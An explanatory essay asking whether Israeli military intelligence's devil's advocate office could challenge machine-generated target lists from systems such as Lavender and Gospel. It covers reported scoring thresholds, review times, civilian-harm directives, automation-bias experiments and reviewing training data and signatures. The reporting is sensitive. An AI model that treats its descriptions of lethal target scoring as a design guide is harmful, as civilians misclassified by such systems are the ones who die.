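# Can devil's advocate offices challenge machine-generated target lists?

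## Dissent offices and machine-made target lists

A dissent office is a permanent unit that challenges the conclusions of the intelligence service it belongs to. The best-known one is part of Aman, the Israeli military's intelligence directorate, which set it up after the 1973 war. It is officially called the Control Department, but Israelis more often call it the Devil's Advocate Unit or Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its officers select estimates (written judgements on large questions, such as whether a neighbour is preparing for war) and argue against them.

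Militaries now also use software that sorts through surveillance data and proposes particular people and buildings for attack. Each proposal is a nomination, and the data, model, rules and settings behind it make up a nominating system. Nominations are much narrower conclusions than intelligence estimates, and there are far more of them. Some are false positives, meaning that the person or building is not a lawful target. An office that argues against the army's conclusions might catch these errors, depending on how its officers challenge an estimate and how a phone record leads to an air strike.

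### The Control Department

Aman did not predict the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in October 1973. Prime Minister Golda Meir appointed a commission under Chief Justice Shimon Agranat to investigate, and the reforms that followed were meant to keep any one view from going unopposed. Kuperwasser (2007), in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms*, describes several. The army's regional commands began to write analyses that competed with Aman's, and the Mossad, the Foreign Ministry and the internal security service Shin Bet formed their own analysis departments. Within Aman, any analyst could write a "different opinion" memo disputing their own department's conclusion, and the Control Department raised objections full-time.

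In *פרקליט השטן* ("The Devil's Advocate"), Maarachot's 2023 history of the department, David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza explain why the memos were not enough. They argue that researchers stake their identity on their intellect, so they defend their conclusions as they would defend their pride, and that nobody reliably finds his own blind spots. Kuperwasser gives this argument some support when he reports that analysts seldom write the memos, although senior officers do not criticise those who do. His own explanation is milder, that the official assessment may already reflect the analyst's objection.

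The officers begin a challenge by writing a short statement of what Aman currently believes, which is harder than it sounds. Sternberg and his co-authors give the example of an estimate that war has become more likely because of the risk of miscalculation. "More likely" may still mean unlikely, and "miscalculation" shifts part of the responsibility to Israel's own behaviour, so the estimate counts as correct whether or not a war follows. Sometimes the officers can copy the thesis from a document, or a decision maker asks them to check a particular claim. Otherwise they piece the thesis together from meetings and presentations, or borrow it from journalists, academics or foreign diplomats who have put it more bluntly.

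The next step is for someone to reread the evidence. In the early 2000s, Israeli intelligence was split over Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader. One camp believed he had planned the second intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000, while the other believed events had dragged him along. Yossi Ben Ari, a senior Aman officer, was able to review all the intelligence on this one question by himself in about a month. He looked for an order from Arafat to carry out attacks or start the uprising, found none, and concluded that Aman's leaders had no basis for saying Arafat had planned it. The Maarachot article leaves open whether he was right, since the intelligence collectors may have missed such an order.

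In the classic form of the exercise, the officer next writes a counter-thesis. Suppose the research division judges that Hamas, the Palestinian movement that ruled Gaza, does not intend to start a round of fighting next summer. The officer writes that Hamas does intend to, gathers every observation, assumption and argument that supports the claim, and deliberately leaves out the evidence against it. He does not have to believe the claim, because his role is like that of a lawyer who makes the best case for a client and lets the judge decide.

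According to Kuperwasser, the devil's advocate office sends its papers directly to the office of the Director of Military Intelligence and all the major decision makers, so the department being criticised cannot withhold them. He says the office is staffed by experienced officers whom the analysts respect, and that it also writes unprompted papers on sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment considers unlikely. Kuperwasser headed Aman's research division for five years, until 2006. His praise is more credible because the office was criticising his own analysts, but he is also defending his old service. Other heads of research bodies doubt the value of the arrangement.

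The officers can publish their findings without warning, to shock, or they can show them to the analysts first and work the criticism into the discussion. Shock attracts attention, but a small office gets most of its information from colleagues, who stop talking when they are angry. Cooperation keeps colleagues talking but makes harsh criticism awkward.

### Four ways of disagreeing

For years, the department's flagship product was arguing the exact opposite. This is devil's advocacy in the strict sense, because the writer is assigned the position. In a 2017 article, two of the department's officers set out a fuller scheme, which the Maarachot article adopts. It has four approaches: devil's advocate, shadow, alternative thinking and peer review.

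In the shadow approach, the department works as a rival team. Its officers read the same intelligence as the research division and write their own conclusions. If the two teams agree, the decision maker can act with more confidence, and if they disagree, the discussion can focus on where they differ. Such disagreement is authentic dissent, because the dissenters hold the opposing view. The approach is demanding, since the shadow team has to know the subject nearly as well as the people who study it all year.

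In alternative thinking, the officers look for questions that nobody in the service has asked, rather than reversing the estimate or producing a parallel one. These include questions the service could answer by piecing together information it already has. For the estimate about Hamas and next summer, they might ask whether a different group could start the fighting. Peer review, which other organisations call red teaming, stays closest to the text. The reviewer marks what is strong, weak or unclear in the argument, without claiming that the conclusion is wrong. This produces a list of observations, whereas each of the other approaches produces a complete thesis.

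Nearly all of this work needs a stated argument to challenge. It also needs people, and the book concedes that a small office cannot write on every subject or keep up with events. Its papers lose their value if it covers too much, and people forget that it exists if it publishes too rarely. Kobi Michael, who reviewed the book in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, highlights its last chapter, which predicts that as more data enlarges the intelligence enterprise, the department will fall further behind it in reading capacity and technical skill.

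### From data to a strike

Most of what the public knows about machine nomination of targets comes from the war in Gaza that began in October 2023, and the accounts conflict. Anonymous intelligence officers described two systems in +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* (November 2023) and *Lavender* (2024). The Israel Defense Forces rejects much of what they said, most fully in a statement on its data tools (IDF, 2024), last updated in October 2026. Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, picks out buildings and other structures, including tunnels, command posts and the family homes of suspected militants, while Lavender concerns people.

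Lavender draws on surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents, according to the officers. Human Rights Watch (2024) bases its account of how the system probably uses this data on a February 2023 lecture by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. He described a tool that finds suspects by positive-unlabelled learning. Its developers give the model a set of people whom the military already regards as militants, and a much larger set about whom it has made no judgement. The model finds characteristics that the first group share and rates everyone else by how closely they match. Human Rights Watch believes that the tool was either Lavender or a closely related system.

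A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, then the unit's commander, gives examples of such characteristics, including being in a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses. Each is a signature, a measurable pattern used as a proxy for membership of an armed group, which nobody can observe directly.

The officers told +972 Magazine that almost everyone in Gaza had a rating from 1 to 100. Someone has to set a threshold before these ratings produce a list of nominations. Everyone rated at or above the threshold is on the list, so lowering it can only add names, and the people it adds are those the model rates as less likely to be militants. A senior officer, identified as B., said that his colleagues attacked at a lower threshold on days when they didn't have enough targets. He said that the system produced 37,000 potential human targets at its peak, but that the number changed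 all the time with the definition of a Hamas operative.

The IDF denies that any such list exists. It describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence on members of armed groups, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It says an analyst may not identify someone as a target merely because the person's name is in the database. This is hard to reconcile with the lecture, in which the Unit 8200 officer spoke of ranking people and choosing a threshold. Both accounts could be true if the tool in the lecture was not Lavender, or if the IDF left the scoring out of its description.

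Less is known about Gospel. Human Rights Watch thinks it probably uses the same kind of learning. Elliott, in *Expedient or Reckless?*, guesses that if many reports about one militant mention the same address, the software flags that address for the analyst. In Gaza, the address would probably be the militant's family home. The IDF similarly says that Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects that deserve an analyst's attention.

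A target that passes the identification stage can go into a target bank, a list of people and places to attack later. Commanders had reason to want a full bank. Sources told +972 Magazine that in 2014 and 2021 the air force struck 100 to 200 targets a day and ran out of targets of military value within weeks.

The accounts differ most on the human check. Under the IDF's rules, a trained analyst must examine the basis of each suggestion, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and neither may rely on the software alone. B. said he gave each name about 20 seconds and checked only that the target was a man, often by listening to a voice, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. He did this dozens of times a day and said that he added nothing but a stamp of approval. The 20 seconds are one officer's figure for suspected junior militants in the first weeks of the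 war, and no published record confirms it. Elliott notes that the IDF had not explicitly denied it when he wrote in April 2024. He suspects that the IDF is truthfully describing the procedure as designed, and the officers what they did under pressure.

According to the same sources, the army dropped the fuller checks because the system had passed a test. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and judged 90% of them correct. The sample was large enough, since 300 names would give a margin of error of only about three percentage points. But the army was assessing its own system, and it counted a name as correct if the person was affiliated with Hamas, which is a broader category than lawful targets. The result also applied only to the threshold in use that week. If the 90% rate still held when the list peaked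 at 37,000 people, 3,700 of them had no such affiliation.

The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whom Elliott cites, describe a "target room" where legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then review the machine's recommendations and sometimes send them back. Elliott doubts that they had enough time. The air force announced 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of its campaign, or 36 an hour, and he guesses that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target, with no breaks. The number of targets and the number of lawyers are both uncertain. The IDF's spokesperson counted only 2,687 targets in the first five days, and the military had vetted some of those sites long before.

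Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied to Elliott in the comments. He objected that armies do not require a lawyer on every file, and that Elliott should have been more suspicious of reports from unnamed sources. He also recalled that his questions about a file had several times prevented a strike that would have killed civilians. His experience is a good argument for this kind of review, which is difficult at a high tempo.

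An operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF requires a separate assessment of expected civilian harm for each attack and forbids approving attacks by category. Sources for +972 Magazine instead described general directives such as "Collateral Damage 5", which let them act on every file with five or fewer predicted civilian deaths. To find the targeted person, officers used another tool, "Where's Daddy?", which tracks a phone and alerts them when its owner enters a given place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that a tool with this function exists, but could not document when or where the military used any of these systems.

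### The pace of nomination

In the most quoted comparison, Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the IDF's general staff, told an interviewer in 2023 that the military had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 operation the new machine produced 100 in a day. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase. Mimran gave a lower estimate in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). He said a group of 20 officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and Gospel with its associated systems about 200 in 10 to 12 days, which makes the machine roughly 50 to 120 times faster. The multiple is uncertain because Kochavi chose a slow period as his baseline and Mimran was estimating, but by either figure the machine does a year's work in a week or less.

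Alongside the software, the military created a Targets Administrative Division in 2019 with hundreds of officers and soldiers. One of them told +972 Magazine that they worked from a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. By 10 November 2023 the IDF had attacked 15,000 targets in 35 days, about 430 a day, compared with about 136 a day in 2021. The IDF maintains that it can work both quickly and carefully. It told reporters, in a story that the NZ Herald carried, that an officer must sign off on every recommendation and that the tools have, if anything, reduced harm to civilians.

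The United States has its own system, Maven, from Palantir. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026, and press reports credit Maven with helping to strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours. That figure counts attacks rather than proposed targets, so it is not directly comparable with Kochavi's 100 a day. A strike in the same war hit a school in Minab. On the Israeli side, Colonel Rotem Bashi, who commands the IDF's data unit Matzpen, told Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* that headquarters, ground troops, pilots and naval vessels now all have the same system with the same data.

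### An estimate and a nomination compared

Ben Ari spent a month on one question. At that rate, one officer would need about 3,000 years to review 37,000 names, compared with 206 hours, or five working weeks, at B.'s rate. The file on a junior suspect is presumably much thinner than the file on Arafat, so the difference in care is smaller than the difference in time, but still very large.

The form of a conclusion also affects how an officer can challenge it. An officer can write ten pages defending the opposite of "Hamas does not intend to fight next summer", but a rating of 83 has no such opposite to defend, only other possible ratings.

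In principle, a devil's advocate can challenge individual names. The original devil's advocate was a Catholic office that argued against candidates for sainthood, one at a time and without time pressure, for nearly 400 years. The Church closed the office in 1983 and, by a count in Maarachot, recognised more saints in the next two decades than in all the centuries before.

| | Estimate before the Control Department | Nomination by a system such as Gospel or Lavender |
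|---|---|---|
| Number of items | A few large questions a year | 100 a day from Gospel in 2021 (Kochavi); up to 37,000 people on Lavender's widest setting (B.) |
| Time available | About a month in Ben Ari's case | About 20 seconds (B.); a full examination by an analyst, of no stated length (IDF) |
| Form of the conclusion | A written argument about what an enemy intends | A score above a threshold, or a suggested building |
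| Who reads the challenge | The Director of Military Intelligence and the major decision makers | Lawyers and commanders can reject a target, but in neither account does anyone write the case against it |
| What happens if the conclusion is wrong | The country misses a coming war, or prepares for one that never comes | An attack kills people who were not lawful targets, and a fault in the scoring can repeat across the list |

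## The view that scale defeats dissent

Many critics of machine targeting believe that software now proposes targets faster than anyone can challenge them. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht, warn in *Testing the Limits* (2026) that an army's practical capacity to verify targets "risks being overwhelmed by the very speed and scale" of these systems. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argued in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that software that militaries present as a mere aid could "constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement" in legally significant decisions. In an interview reposted by The Guardian Nigeria, the political theorist Elke Schwarz spoke of a "radical acceleration" in how armies find and attack targets. The International Committee of the Red Cross also fears that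 AI could increase the pace and scale of war.

These writers discuss human review in general. Their argument is even stronger against a dissent office, which is far smaller than the staff that produces the targets and whose work is added to the ordinary checks.

### The hours

An analyst who checks a nomination properly reads the intelligence behind it, looks for signs of mistaken identity and makes sure that the information is current. If we assume that this takes two hours, checking the 37,000 names that Lavender reportedly produced at its peak would take one analyst 74,000 hours, or 37 years at 2,000 hours a year. A thick file could take much longer.

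| Time per nomination | Hours for 37,000 names | Analyst-years | Analysts needed for 1,000 nominations a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 30 minutes | 18,500 | 9 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 74,000 | 37 | 250 |
| 8 hours | 296,000 | 148 | 1,000 |

The last column assumes eight-hour shifts and no days off. If each analyst works five days a week, the army needs 350 people to keep 250 on duty.

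According to Shoker and Dorsey, the United States claims a pace of a thousand targets a day for its systems in Iran. They also report that it struck 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so it did not attack at the claimed pace for long. Checking only the targets struck would take 86 analysts a day, and the real number would be higher because reviewers also have to read the nominations they reject.

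If each check took two hours, a dissent office of ten officers could check 40 nominations a day. At that rate, it would need almost four years to check the Gaza list, and on a day with 1,000 nominations it would leave 960 unchecked.

However, 37 analyst-years is not much work for a state. Israel's Targets Administrative Division already has hundreds of officers and soldiers, and 300 people could check the whole list in about 31 working days. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that an American corps using Maven needed 20 people to match a targeting cell that had relied on more than 2,000 support staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the army had kept 250 of those staff as reviewers, it would still have cut the total by more than 85%.

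The pessimists are therefore right that the volume of nominations would overwhelm a small office that tried to challenge every one, but a rich state could staff a full review of each case if it chose to. It would have to decide early, because analysts need language skills and local knowledge that an army cannot teach in the first week of a war. The Pentagon has been moving in the other direction. Shoker and Dorsey cite Pentagon figures showing that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which works to reduce civilian harm, shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025.

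All these figures are for one person checking each file. If a second person had to argue against every nomination, the number of analysts needed would rise from 250 to 500.

### What a challenger could write

It is unclear what a devil's advocate office would write, even with enough staff, because a target list consists of thousands of small claims about particular people and buildings, with no single thesis to argue against.

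Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, describes two ways a human reviewer can catch a false positive. The first is to re-examine the data the software used. Wolf thinks it unlikely that anyone could retrace how the software combined so many signatures, especially under time pressure, so the reviewer would fall back on asking, "Does this look right?" The second is to bring in evidence the software did not have. This is a much better basis for an objection, but someone has to collect the evidence first, and two hours may not be enough.

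Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists obstacles to understanding a nomination besides the mathematics, including classified sources, commercial secrets and missing documentation. A reviewer who cannot see how reliable the data are is applying the law to a description of the situation that he cannot test.

Assigned opposition also works poorly when most of the names are correct. If 90% are, as the army's sample of Lavender's output suggested, an advocate who argues against every name will be wrong nine times out of ten. Commanders would soon stop reading the objections. An advocate who argues against intelligence estimates is usually wrong too, but reading several mistaken papers a year is worth a director's time if one of them might prevent a surprise attack.

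A challenger who works from the list also sees only what the software put there. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a commander whose aircraft have minutes of fuel left when an AI highlights one building on a crowded screen. The software has selected an option for him before he has compared it with any other. An objection to choosing that building would not show him his other options.

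Someone with authority also has to read the objections. If reviewers objected to 100 of 1,000 daily nominations and a commander spent five minutes on each objection, he would need more than eight hours a day. He could delegate the reading, but only to people with less power to stop an operation or question its direction.

### Real and self-made urgency

Some of this time pressure is avoidable. *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* distinguishes situations where time is inherently short from those where a military has created the shortage itself. A ship's crew facing an incoming missile has seconds whatever its procedures are, while an air force working through a list of family homes usually has longer.

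Elliott made a similar point in his reply to Cox. On 8 October 2023 Israel had no troops in Gaza, and the main danger to its forces was rocket fire. He doubted that all 3,600 targets announced in the first 100 hours were active launch sites, so he thought the army could have taken more time to examine many of them.

A strike on a person can still be urgent because people move, but the urgency applies to only part of the check. Wolf distinguishes deciding that someone belongs to a class of lawful targets from finding and identifying that person before an attack. An analyst can decide whether a man is a militant days before he comes home. Only his location, his identity and the presence of civilians need checking at the last minute.

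### The duty to verify

The law of war makes it difficult for an army short of reviewers to check only a sample of its targets. Article 57(2)(a)(i) of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the target is a military objective. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, but Wolf considers the rule likely to be part of customary law, which binds states regardless of the treaties they have joined.

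A sample of several hundred names can show that most of a list is correct, but not that the man in a particular house was correctly listed. The ICRC holds that "technical indicators can never substitute" for human judgement about whether an attack on a person or object is lawful, though on this view a score may inform that judgement.

The meaning of "feasible" is open to argument. Wolf reads it as what is practically possible, given both humanitarian and military considerations. A state may weigh the civilians a precaution would spare against its military disadvantages, such as the same number of operators processing fewer targets because each review takes longer. In his example, a precaution that halves the error rate is worth more when two in ten names are wrong than when one in 100 is.

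The Gaza figures show how much the error rate matters. Suppose that checking each of the 37,000 names for two hours would catch half the errors. If two in ten names were wrong, the check would remove 3,700 people from the list and take 20 analyst-hours per person removed. If one in 100 were wrong, it would remove 185 people and take 400 hours for each. At the 10% error rate that the army's sample suggested, it would remove 1,850 people and take 40 hours, or one working week, for each. There would be other drawbacks, such as militants escaping during the delay, but it would be hard to call a week of an analyst's time unfeasible.

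Human Rights Watch adds that an attacker cannot create the time pressure and then use it as an excuse to skip precautions. This is an argument about how courts and states should read the treaty, whose text does not mention urgency the attacker created. Shoker and Dorsey go further and argue that software can raise the legal standard, because it may make additional precautions feasible.

None of this requires an army to have a devil's advocate. Article 57 obliges it to find out what the target is, and an ordinary analyst can do that without arguing the opposite case. Wolf also thinks the duty covers earlier decisions, such as the choice of signatures and threshold, so checking each name would not be enough to fulfil it.

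### Do people overrule the machine?

Pessimists also expect reviewers to agree with the software whatever it proposes, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is good. Recent experiments with soldiers and cadets have found less automation bias than the pessimists predict.

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler built a close replica of an AI targeting system and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary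 Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) reports no evidence of automation bias, although he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The reported results are limited because they concern willingness to approve a strike, not the ability to spot a mistaken target. Someone can distrust software and still approve most of what it proposes. When Schneier (2026) posted the abstract on his blog in *AI for Military Support*, a reader wondered whether the participants would have behaved differently if nobody had been studying them. A survey also cannot easily reproduce the fatigue of an officer reviewing his fortieth name of the day.

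Kahn and colleagues measured errors directly by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and to members of the public in nine countries. To compare with the cadets, they selected 702 university-educated members of the public aged 25 or younger. Each participant judged whether ten aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of their wings and tails, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could keep or change their first answer.

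In the easier trials with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public 9.0%. These rates understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include trials in which the advice was correct. In the trials with wrong advice alone, after adjustment for differences between the groups, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%. If reviewers in Gaza had approved wrong names at the cadets' rate of 8.3%, about 300 of 3,700 would have got through.

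The researchers also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%. These figures probably overstate distrust, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched, and the number of trials suggests that they included people who had agreed with the machine from the start.

Participants in the test were also better placed to judge than people reviewing a target list. They formed their own opinion before they heard the machine's answer, and in the easier trials they could see enough of the aircraft to get the answer right. B. started from the machine's answer and had almost nothing to compare it with. An army could copy part of the experiment by having analysts judge a file before they see the rating, though this would take more time.

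The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people wrongly defer to a machine more often when it is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers who had heard that Lavender was right 90% of the time had good reason to be less vigilant, and would have found it harder to notice the 10% it got wrong.

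Civilian experiments are less reassuring. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people who disagreed with an AI switched to its answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined questions on which an AI had low confidence, where a human check should have been most useful. On the 76 questions that the AI got wrong, people working alone were right 19.3% of the time and people who saw the AI's two best answers were right 24.6% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. On the questions that the AI got right, seeing its answers raised accuracy by 17 percentage points.

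Together, the experiments are good evidence that trained people do not automatically defer, but weaker evidence that those people would catch the wrong names on a target list. They do not address the argument about hours. Kahn and colleagues note that an army can cause the same failure by ordering its staff to trust a system more than it deserves. The officers in Gaza described something closer to this when they said that the army had dropped the fuller checks. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much uncertainty the commanders were willing to accept. In either version, the error rate depended more on a decision by the reviewer's superiors than on the reviewer's psychology.

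### Slowing the machine down

If there are too many nominations for each reviewer, an army can add reviewers or reduce the nominations, and many critics want fewer nominations. Human Rights Watch asks states to keep the speed and scale of these systems "within the cognitive capacities of users", and it wants a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions until such rules are in place. More than 200 civil society groups and advocates have called for an immediate halt, according to JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). They fear that humans in the loop will merely be "rubber-stamping" attacks at greater speed. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, Marijan makes the more modest request that operators and commanders have enough time, training, authority and institutional support to question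 a recommendation.

Human Rights Watch does not specify a daily cap on nominations, but an army could calculate one from its staffing. If *A* analysts each work *h* hours a day and a proper check takes *t* hours, the system should make no more than *Ah/t* nominations a day. With 60 analysts, eight-hour shifts and two-hour checks, the cap is 240. If the system produces 1,000 a day, the backlog grows by 760 a day and passes 5,000 within a week, which will create pressure to shorten the checks.

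A cap could also improve the list. A system limited to 240 names would presumably submit those with the highest ratings. If higher-rated names are more likely to be correct, a smaller share of the list will be wrong.

The weak point is *t*, because a commander who wants more targets can cut each check from two hours to two minutes. The same 60 analysts can then process 14,400 nominations a day without exceeding the cap. To prevent this, the rule would have to specify what a check includes, and someone outside the targeting staff would have to enforce it.

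Commanders would have strong reasons to resist a cap. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026), a former senior military official says that about two weeks into any war, an army has worked through its prepared list and starts demanding new targets. Noah Sylvia's *AI at war in Iran* (RUSI, 2026) describes growing pressure to create targets more quickly. Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz, whom Elliott quotes, argue that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome of such systems". If they are right, a cap would remove the main reason for buying the software.

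Shereshevsky worries about expansion for a different reason. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have always left many alone, partly because they could not find or strike them all. In his illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets a year and a machine finds 50 a day. Even if every additional target passed a careful check, the destruction would be far greater, and dissent about individual targets would not prevent it.

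Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, a law professor in Jerusalem, have therefore considered limits on the strikes themselves. States could presume that a machine-assisted strike is illegal if the expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed level, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. The second rule would take most junior suspects off the list, so full review would take much less work. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define, and that fighters might respond to stricter limits by hiding among civilians even more. He also leaves open whether an army in a bitter urban war would destroy less without the software.

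### The military's reply

Defenders of the systems answer that trained people already check every target. An article in JUSTICE, a journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, makes the IDF's case that the AI only helps to gather intelligence and that staff and legal advisers check the target afterwards. Global Security Review makes a similar case for the American process, in which commanders still decide what risks to accept. It adds that fewer people can now do in minutes what once took a large staff weeks. It presents this speed as a benefit, but critics object to the same speed, since a procedure can include every necessary check and still leave too little time for any of them.

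The second part of the reply is that speed and automation protect civilians. Palantir engineers told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that their software can scan for civilians near a target whom analysts might miss, and that users confirm or reject what it finds. People can also reject a machine's correct answer. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it.

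Speed itself is harder to defend. An article in Wavell Room, a British site for military debate, describes "tactical patience", which armies use to reduce civilian casualties by slowing down to see more and develop more options. In principle, AI could save time early in the process and leave more for patience at the end, but the article warns that this oversimplifies targeting because the earlier assessments need time too. Shoker and Dorsey cite a count by the monitoring group Airwars of nearly 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran in the first 40 days of the war. Without a comparable campaign at a slower pace, that count cannot show whether speed raised or lowered the toll.

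The Pentagon told Congress that new tools, including an AI assistant and a layer of civilian data for Maven, had cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97% in an Army exercise. If target checks sped up by the same amount, a two-hour check would take 3.6 minutes. One analyst could then get through all 37,000 names in little more than a year, and eight could handle 1,000 nominations a day. But knowing where civilians are is a different problem from knowing whether a particular man belongs to an armed group, and Shoker and Dorsey object that a faster check is not necessarily more accurate.

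## The view that dissent should move to the system

A devil's advocate can attack the argument behind the system that produced a target list, though the list itself contains no argument. When an army accepts the names that score above a threshold, it accepts a general claim, such as that people who share chat groups with known militants and often change phones are probably militants themselves. An officer can write the case against that claim much as he would against an intelligence estimate. If he is right, he has found a shared error, a single mistake that affects many nominations.

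Two officers who spent two weeks on a paper challenging the system would use 160 hours. In that time they could check 80 names, at two hours each, of the 37,000 that Lavender reportedly produced.

Reviewing the nominating system's data, assumptions, settings and results also slows the army less than fully checking every name. Yossi Sariel, the former commander of Unit 8200, wanted a machine that would remove a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, according to the +972 Magazine investigation archived by the AI Incident Database. Fully checking every name would restore that bottleneck, so commanders have less reason to resist a system review unless it recommends switching something off.

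### Treger's map

The most detailed argument for moving dissent to the system comes from Clareta Treger, a reserve major in the Israeli military, who wrote the sixth chapter of Maarachot's history of the Control Department. According to INSS, the head of Aman wrote an introduction to the book and gave its authors his 2022 award for creative thinking, although neither commits Aman to her proposals.

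Treger classifies the department's work by subject and by stage. The subject ranges from the enemy to the service's own organisation. The stage ranges from the production floor, her term for where officers collect, select and process raw material, to the finished product, such as an estimate almost ready for the director. The department has traditionally concentrated on nearly finished papers about the enemy. Treger suggests that it may need to give more weight to the organisation and to the early stages.

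She accepts that this would leave less time for the classic work, which is a serious drawback. In October 2023 Aman failed to foresee the Hamas attack, the kind of surprise the Control Department was set up to prevent.

Her first argument is the volume of data. Analysts used to work with a limited number of reports, which they knew well and a reviewer could reread, as Ben Ari did for Arafat. Nobody can reread the millions of records that an algorithm processes. People were already missing most of the material before algorithms were introduced. Treger cites measurements from 2010 in one collection organisation, whose staff processed less than 1% of the items in its databases and passed on less than 1% of those. Analysts said that only a few percent of what reached them added anything important, so at most a few items in a million shaped their understanding.

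A reviewer who sees only the nearly finished paper can check whether its conclusion follows from the algorithm's output, but not whether the output was any good. Treger concludes that to challenge machine-based products, the department must get involved much closer to where they are produced. She admits that it is hard to dispute an algorithm's output directly, but thinks the department can test whether the data are reliable, whether the officers have translated their question into the right signatures and, sometimes, whether they have interpreted the result correctly.

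Treger's chapter is about intelligence assessment, so applying it to target lists is an inference. The inference is reasonable because she describes the same technique of searching mass data for signatures, and one of her examples is a model that predicts which individuals will carry out attacks. But readers can argue about an intelligence estimate for weeks, while an army may act on a target nomination the same day. A fault that would lead to a poor estimate in assessment could, in targeting, kill people before a reviewer found it.

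### Faults on the production floor

Treger divides the faults into those in the data and those in the algorithm's design. She gives few examples, but most of the faults plausibly have a counterpart in a system that nominates targets.

Her first concern is that the data may not represent the cases that matter. For example, if only part of a population uses some technology, records from that technology leave out everyone else. She expects this problem to be severe for intelligence services because they favour high-quality secret sources, which already give a skewed picture. The usual methods of positive-unlabelled learning assume that the known militants in the training set are a fair sample of all militants. If most known militants are commanders who constantly use their phones, the model will flag heavy phone users.

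People also choose which databases and dates to include, and whom to use as examples. Fortune (2024), summarising the Lavender investigation, reported that the training data included some Palestinian civil defence workers, who do rescue and firefighting work. If the developers labelled them as militants, the model learned to flag similar people as militants.

Training data can also include facts that result from the outcome the model is meant to predict. Treger imagines a service that wants to predict who will carry out an attack and trains a model on people detained for terrorist activity. The model learns that arrest is an important predictor of an attack, although many of the arrests came after the attacks. It will appear very accurate in training, where the attackers have arrest records. When the service uses it to look for future attackers, it will miss those who have not yet been arrested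 and give high ratings to people arrested for other reasons.

A nominating system could make the same mistake less obviously. Suppose one of its inputs is the number of intelligence reports that mention a person. Known militants appear in many reports because analysts have been watching them, so the model could score well in testing by learning whom the service already suspects. A reviewer could check for this by retesting the model without any input that exists only because of earlier suspicion.

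Other records may be wrong, incomplete or out of date, and Treger warns that an enemy may have planted the errors. An armed group that knew the army was looking for frequent phone changes could order its members to keep their phones. The members would become harder to find, while civilians who changed phones for ordinary reasons would stay on the list.

The most basic design fault is using signatures that poorly capture the question an army needs to answer, which is whether a person is a lawful target. A high rating helps to answer it only if the people in the training set are lawful targets and the person resembles them in a way that makes someone a lawful target.

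A signature that works in peacetime may fail in war. Treger's example of a sudden change of context is the move from routine to emergency. Human Rights Watch found that the tools used in Gaza apparently relied partly on data Israel had collected before the fighting. Its press release *Gaza* adds that military data are often incomplete and "not fully representative" of the setting where an army uses the tool. Frequent changes of address, one of the signs in Sariel's book, became normal once the war drove most of Gaza's population from their homes. Unless someone corrected for this, civilians' ratings would have risen because they had fled.

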